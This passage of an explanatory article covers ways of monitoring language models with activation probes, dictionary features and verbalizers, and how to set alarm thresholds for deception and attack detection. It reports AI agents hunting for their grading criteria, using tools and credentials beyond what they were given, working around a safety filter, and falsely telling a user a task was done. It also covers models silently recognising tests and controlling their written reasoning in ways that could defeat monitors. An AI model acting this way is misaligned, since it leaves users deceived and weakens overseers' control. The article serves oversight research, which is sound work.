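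A dictionary may not be necessary for this. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages it scored highest, and the DeepMind team expects the same method would have worked on its data. For the company's refund probe, those passages would mostly be from angry people, many of whom had never asked for a refund. Engineers who do use a dictionary don't need one for the model they want to monitor, because they are examining the data. They could use an open model that already has a dictionary.

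Both checks still require judgement. If a feature for menacing language separates harmful from harmless requests, the engineers have to decide whether menace is part of what they mean by harm.

### Selecting discovered features by concept

A named concept can also serve as a search term for features that the model already has. Anthropic used this method while training Claude Mythos Preview, and described it in the April 2026 system card, the safety report published with the model:

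1. Researchers listed concepts that worried them, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task as intended).
2. An automated pipeline produced contrasting pairs of examples for the concepts.
3. The researchers used the pairs to pick matching features from a sparse autoencoder, trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They added features that had stood out in earlier investigations.
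4. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each transcript.
5. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
6. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers discarded clusters in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
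7. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable behaviour and read the most concerning ones themselves.

The sorting and filtering are essential because each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts by design, and these false alarms add up across many features.

Anthropic describes three of the episodes that this process found. In one, the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another, the model couldn't finish a task with its browser tools, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active. In the third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and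 shame over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing so. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represented as moral.

These episodes show that selected features can lead reviewers to behaviour worth knowing about. Anthropic does not report how many flagged transcripts were false alarms or how many bad episodes the features missed, so the method is hard to compare with a trained probe. The troubling actions were also visible in the transcripts, so a language model reading them might have found the same cases.

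A feature that is active during bad behaviour doesn't necessarily promote it. In another session, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it hadn't been given. When the researchers weakened this feature, the model searched less and used ordinary means to do the task. It also searched less when they strengthened the feature moderately, because it more often stopped and refused. High activity in this feature is therefore a reason to look at a transcript, but an overseer can't tell from it whether the model will continue or refuse.

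### Comparing two readings of the same activations

A probe and an activation verbalizer make different kinds of mistakes, so agreement between them can be more convincing than a result from either alone. Anthropic used both to estimate how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested.

The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another model puts Claude into difficult situations. The researchers first removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. They then applied the verbalizer to the token just before each of Claude's turns, where Claude often stores information about its coming reply, and checked each description for signs that Claude recognised a test. They found no awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 83.0% of turns and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, and in most of those turns Claude didn't mention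 it.

For comparison, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed signs of unspoken awareness. Nobody was testing the model in these sessions, so the seven turns are probably errors, and the low rate suggests that the 7.6% isn't mostly noise. However, Anthropic warns that false signs could be more common in real, higher-stakes situations, which would look more like the audits.

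The probe was a difference of means between prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that described the same situation without calling it one. It was somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. This isn't surprising, since Noël's directions for the same concept changed so much with the wording of the prompts. In some cases, though, both methods clearly flagged the same transcript, which made Anthropic more confident that the awareness was real. In one such transcript, a user of an imaginary black market asked the model to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused and discussed the danger of nuclear proliferation as if the request were genuine, while the verbalizer's output described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

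Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence if they make the same errors. Suppose the model recognises a test in 5% of turns, and each method independently catches 60% of those turns and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| One method flags the turn | 39% |
| Both flag it, and their false alarms are independent | 88% |
| Both flag it, and they raise false alarms on exactly the same turns | 27% |

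In the last case, requiring both methods to agree is worse than relying on a single flag, because it discards real cases but no false ones. Both of Anthropic's methods read the same model's activations, and both might respond to an artificial-sounding scenario whether or not the model represents it as a test. The true value of their agreement probably lies between the last two rows.

Disagreement between features and a verbalizer's descriptions can also be useful. In one programming session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model accepted this, then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround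 legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features indicated that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. An overseer with only the features could easily have read the episode as deliberate concealment. This correction is tentative because it rests on the verbalizer's account of the model's opinions.

Anthropic has continued this work with later models. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covered automated monitoring for unspoken awareness of misbehaviour, of being tested and of being graded. It reported that awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranked the new model among the most capable tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence that the model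 may be harder to monitor. The result is also another reason for overseers not to rely on written reasoning alone.

### Splitting a concept or restricting the probe

When one word covers several signals in a model, engineers can train a separate probe for each kind of case. Natarajan and colleagues did this and improved their deception scores somewhat. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) offers a way to test beforehand whether a concept needs separate probes.

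Checkervarty studied probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a model's reply could injure someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The examples for each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. For instruction-following, these included unjustified refusals, answers that contradicted a supplied source, and embellished summaries. Language models wrote most of the training examples. In the main experiment on Gemma-3-27B, a probe typically made half of its eventual gain with 22 examples for the first two concepts, but needed 164 for instruction-following.

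For any single kind of conversation, the probes for all three concepts needed only about 7 to 11 generated examples of that kind to make half the gain, so instructions were no harder to learn than the other two concepts. The concepts differed in how much a probe learned about one kind of conversation from examples of the others.

| Concept | AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on others: generated examples | The same: real examples | Share of the gain that remained without a kind's own examples: generated | The same: real |
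|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 | 90% | 76% |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 | about 67% | 51% |

The company could run the same test before it knew much about its customers. Its engineers would list the kinds of deception they could think of, generate examples of each, train a probe on one kind and test it on the rest. If the probe worked well on all of them, adding more kinds would help little; otherwise, the engineers would need examples of every kind. Checkervarty didn't study deception, but Moustafa and colleagues found that the best lies to train on varied from test to test, which suggests that deception behaves more like instructions than like high-stakes situations.

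High transfer could also come from a shared confounder, such as the recognisable style of one text generator. Transfer scores were lower on real examples for all three concepts.

Engineers can also keep a broad concept and restrict which directions the probe may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, did this with principal components, which are the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Finding them requires no labels, so this is a simple form of bottom-up discovery. The method has four steps:

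1. Record Llama-3.1-8B's activations on role-play scenarios involving deception, and find their 100 largest principal components.
2. For each component, show a language model the eight texts that score highest on it and the eight that score lowest. Ask it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would carry over to other situations.
3. Repeat the rating, and keep the components that get the top score both times. There were 19 of these.
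4. Train a deception probe on the labelled role-play examples, using only those 19 directions.

The table gives the probe's AUROC on two kinds of deception absent from its training data. The last row is an upper limit because Yoo and Skapars chose its components using labelled examples from the test domain.

| Directions available to the probe | Explaining an insider trade | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
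| The full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled test examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing by description closed 78% of the gap on the first test and 25% on the second. On a third test, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The activations therefore contained useful information that the ordinary probe had not used. It had given weight to directions that worked for role-play and little else, and a language model could partly identify better ones from examples alone. This is encouraging, but at 0.662 the sandbagging probe would still make a poor alarm. The results also come from one small model and one training set, and the researchers didn't intervene on the components to check that their descriptions are accurate.

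### What an alarm rate means in practice

A monitor with a very high AUROC may still not make a good alarm. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this in *AgentDecept* with AI agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as shopping, sending emails and managing calendars. The agents work under pressures such as a notice from an authority or a corrupted file. In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own "return label" file, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

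The researchers label such cases by comparing what the agent told the user with the record of what it saw and did, so they mostly don't have to guess its intentions. A language model makes the comparison three times. To train the probes, the researchers run transcripts from Gemini agents through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and use its activations. The probes therefore detect how GLM represents the transcript and can't show what Gemini believed.

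A trajectory is a complete run of a task and averages 16 turns in this benchmark. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other trajectories. Zhang and colleagues set its alarm threshold by the share of neutral turns it flagged, but counted its successes by trajectory. The table shows what this would mean for a million neutral turns plus 100 deceptive trajectories.

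| False positive rate per neutral turn | Neutral turns flagged | Deceptive trajectories caught | Neutral turns flagged per trajectory caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 18.9%, or about 19 | 529 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 56.8%, or about 57 | 352 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 100% | 500 |

Lowering the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% halves the false alarms but also loses two thirds of the catches, so reviewers waste more time for each case found. The catch rates are rough because they come from only 37 deceptive trajectories. The true catch rate at the 2% setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

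Reviewers would probably read whole trajectories, so the company also needs to know how many trajectories contain a false alarm. A million turns make up 62,500 trajectories of 16 turns each. At the 2% setting, about 17,000 of these trajectories (28%) would contain at least one false alarm if false alarms fell on turns independently. The number would drop to 1,250 if the false alarms were so concentrated that every turn in an affected trajectory had one.

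The AUROC suggests that they are fairly concentrated. At the 2% setting, 43.2% of deceptive trajectories score below the threshold, and so below every honest trajectory that sets off the alarm. Because the AUROC is 0.979, the deceptive trajectory can score lower in at most 2.1% of all pairs of one deceptive and one honest trajectory. The alarm can therefore sound on at most 0.021/0.432, or 4.9%, of the honest trajectories in the benchmark. If the company's traffic were similar, its reviewers would receive at most about 3,000 honest trajectories along with the 57 deceptive ones, and between 2% and 4% of the alerts would be correct.

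That is too few for the company to act on an alert automatically, but a second stage could make the alerts useful. Suppose a language model compares each flagged report with the agent's log, confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest ones. Staff would then receive about 51 real cases and 13 to 30 false ones. The second stage can't recover the 43 deceptive trajectories that the probe never flagged, so if it costs little to run, the company would do better to set a looser threshold on the probe.

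AgentDecept also shows that splitting a concept into separate probes can reduce detection. Zhang and colleagues trained further probes for concealment and for evasive wording, and flagged a trajectory if any of the three probes crossed its threshold. At the 2% setting, the combination caught 35.9% of deceptive trajectories, fewer than the single probe caught. This was because nearly all the positive cases were outright false claims, and the extra probes apparently used up part of the allowance for false alarms. Separate probes are worthwhile only if the cases they add are common or serious enough to justify missing others.

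### Production probes with a second stage

Google has deployed this kind of arrangement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These experiments informed Google's monitoring of its public Gemini models. Such requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work, and attackers can bury them in very long prompts.

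The table shows some errors made by three probes and by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests. The "rewritten" attacks are ones that another model had worked into a story.

| Method | Harmless coding requests flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
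| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe that learns which tokens to weight | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. A 90-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only 0.01% of the average. Relying on the highest-scoring individual tokens instead makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. One such probe missed none of these attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The ten-token version, a compromise between the two, worked on long prompts even though the researchers had trained it only on short ones. Training a probe on long prompts directly gave similar results but cost 22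 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a language model, Gemini, by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini classifies the requests in between. The lower threshold can be set well below the score at which the probe alone would flag a request, so Gemini can also catch attacks with intermediate scores that the probe alone would miss.

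The combination, which sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The margins of error are wide, but an advantage is plausible because the probe did better on long prompts and known jailbreaks, while Flash did better on rewritten attacks.

Kramár and colleagues found that, to work broadly, the probes needed both better ways of combining token scores and varied training data, including conversations that turn malicious gradually and harmless ones that look as if they might turn malicious. Even then, the ten-token probe missed 26% of the gradual attacks.

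### Whether probes only postpone the hard part

Security experts can usually tell from the text whether a request is an attack, so Google could build its test sets by having them read examples. Boxo, whose deletion experiments found many directions for deception, argues that probes for deception lack this advantage. These probes are appealing because an overseer can use them without understanding the model, but in Boxo's view the overseer will still need to understand the model later to show that the probe works.

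The company would face the labelling doubts already described whether it used ordinary transcripts, prompted lies or specially trained models. Boxo adds that the company's engineers must also find out how harmless models score, and these may write longer answers or use a different style depending on their training, so a high score might reflect the style.

Boxo accepts probes for jailbreaks and grants that extensive tests of behaviour may turn out to be good enough for deception probes. One commenter replies that an auditor who uses methods that discover features also needs evidence from behaviour, because researchers name features by looking at the texts that activate them, and the best available explanations of behaviour leave a lot out. That is a good answer to anyone who expects a fuller understanding of the model to remove the need for validation, but it doesn't make validating a probe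 any easier.

Another reply is that some uses require much less proof. A developer can block a model's riskiest actions, or have the model redo them, whenever a probe gives a high score. The developer would test the method on specially trained models and then deploy it without being able to check whether it works on the real model. The commenter calls this "obviously scary" but thinks it probably reduces risk on the margin.

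Whether that is right depends on what the company does when the probe raises no alarm. A bad probe wastes some time if it only adds reviews to the existing ones. But if the company cuts other reviews because the probe rarely raises an alarm, a bad probe could leave it worse off than having no probe.

The company could also build up evidence gradually. Smith and colleagues, in their paper on evaluating deception detectors, suggest that a fairly good detector could help researchers gather more. To estimate what it missed, the engineers would also need to check a random sample of the answers it didn't flag. If they checked 3,000 and found no deception, they could be 95% confident that the rate among unflagged answers was below about one in 1,000. That would still allow up to 1,000 missed cases per million unflagged answers. To lower that limit to 100, they would have to check 30,000 and again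 find no deception, and they would have the same doubts about what the model believed in each case.

### Choosing a monitor

The company's engineers can't look up whether their model represents a concept, but they can run tests that point towards one kind of monitor or another. A reasonable order is:

1. Write down what counts as the concept and list the kinds of case it covers. Collect labelled examples of each, along with hard negatives, and keep some kinds for testing only.
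2. Look for unintended differences between the positive and negative examples, using discovered features or the passages on which a trial probe scores highest. Correct the data.
3. Train a probe on each kind of case and test it on the others. Compare the results with a classifier that sees only the text.
4. Search a dictionary or a set of neurons for features that separate the examples, and use a verbalizer on a sample of them.
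5. Change the activation along the most promising directions and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

| Result | Likely situation | Monitor to use |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained on one kind of case works on the others and on reversed test sets, and intervening on its direction has the expected effect | The model represents the concept clearly | One probe trained on all the kinds, with a language model to review uncertain cases |
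| Probes work within each kind but not across kinds, or several narrower features cover different cases | The concept is fragmented | Separate probes or selected features that share one limit on false alarms, or one probe restricted to directions that carry over, followed by review |
| No probe beats the text-only classifier on new data, and no discovered feature matches | The tests have not found the concept | Checks on text, actions and records, with activation probes only for simpler parts of the concept that pass the tests |

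The refund rule belongs in the last row, and the company can enforce it from its order records without a probe. Harmful requests probably belong in the middle row, although one dense probe may work well if its training data cover enough kinds of request. Deception also looks fragmented, so the company could use a probe for statements the model represents as false, check the model's claims about its own actions against the logs, and review a random sample of conversations for true statements that misled customers.

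The engineers should base the threshold on the number of cases they can review. If the second stage can review 1,000 of every million answers, the probe can flag at most 0.1%, and the engineers should measure on real traffic how many known deceptive cases it catches at that threshold. They should repeat the tests after any further training of the model, since the probe wasn't trained on the updated model's activations.
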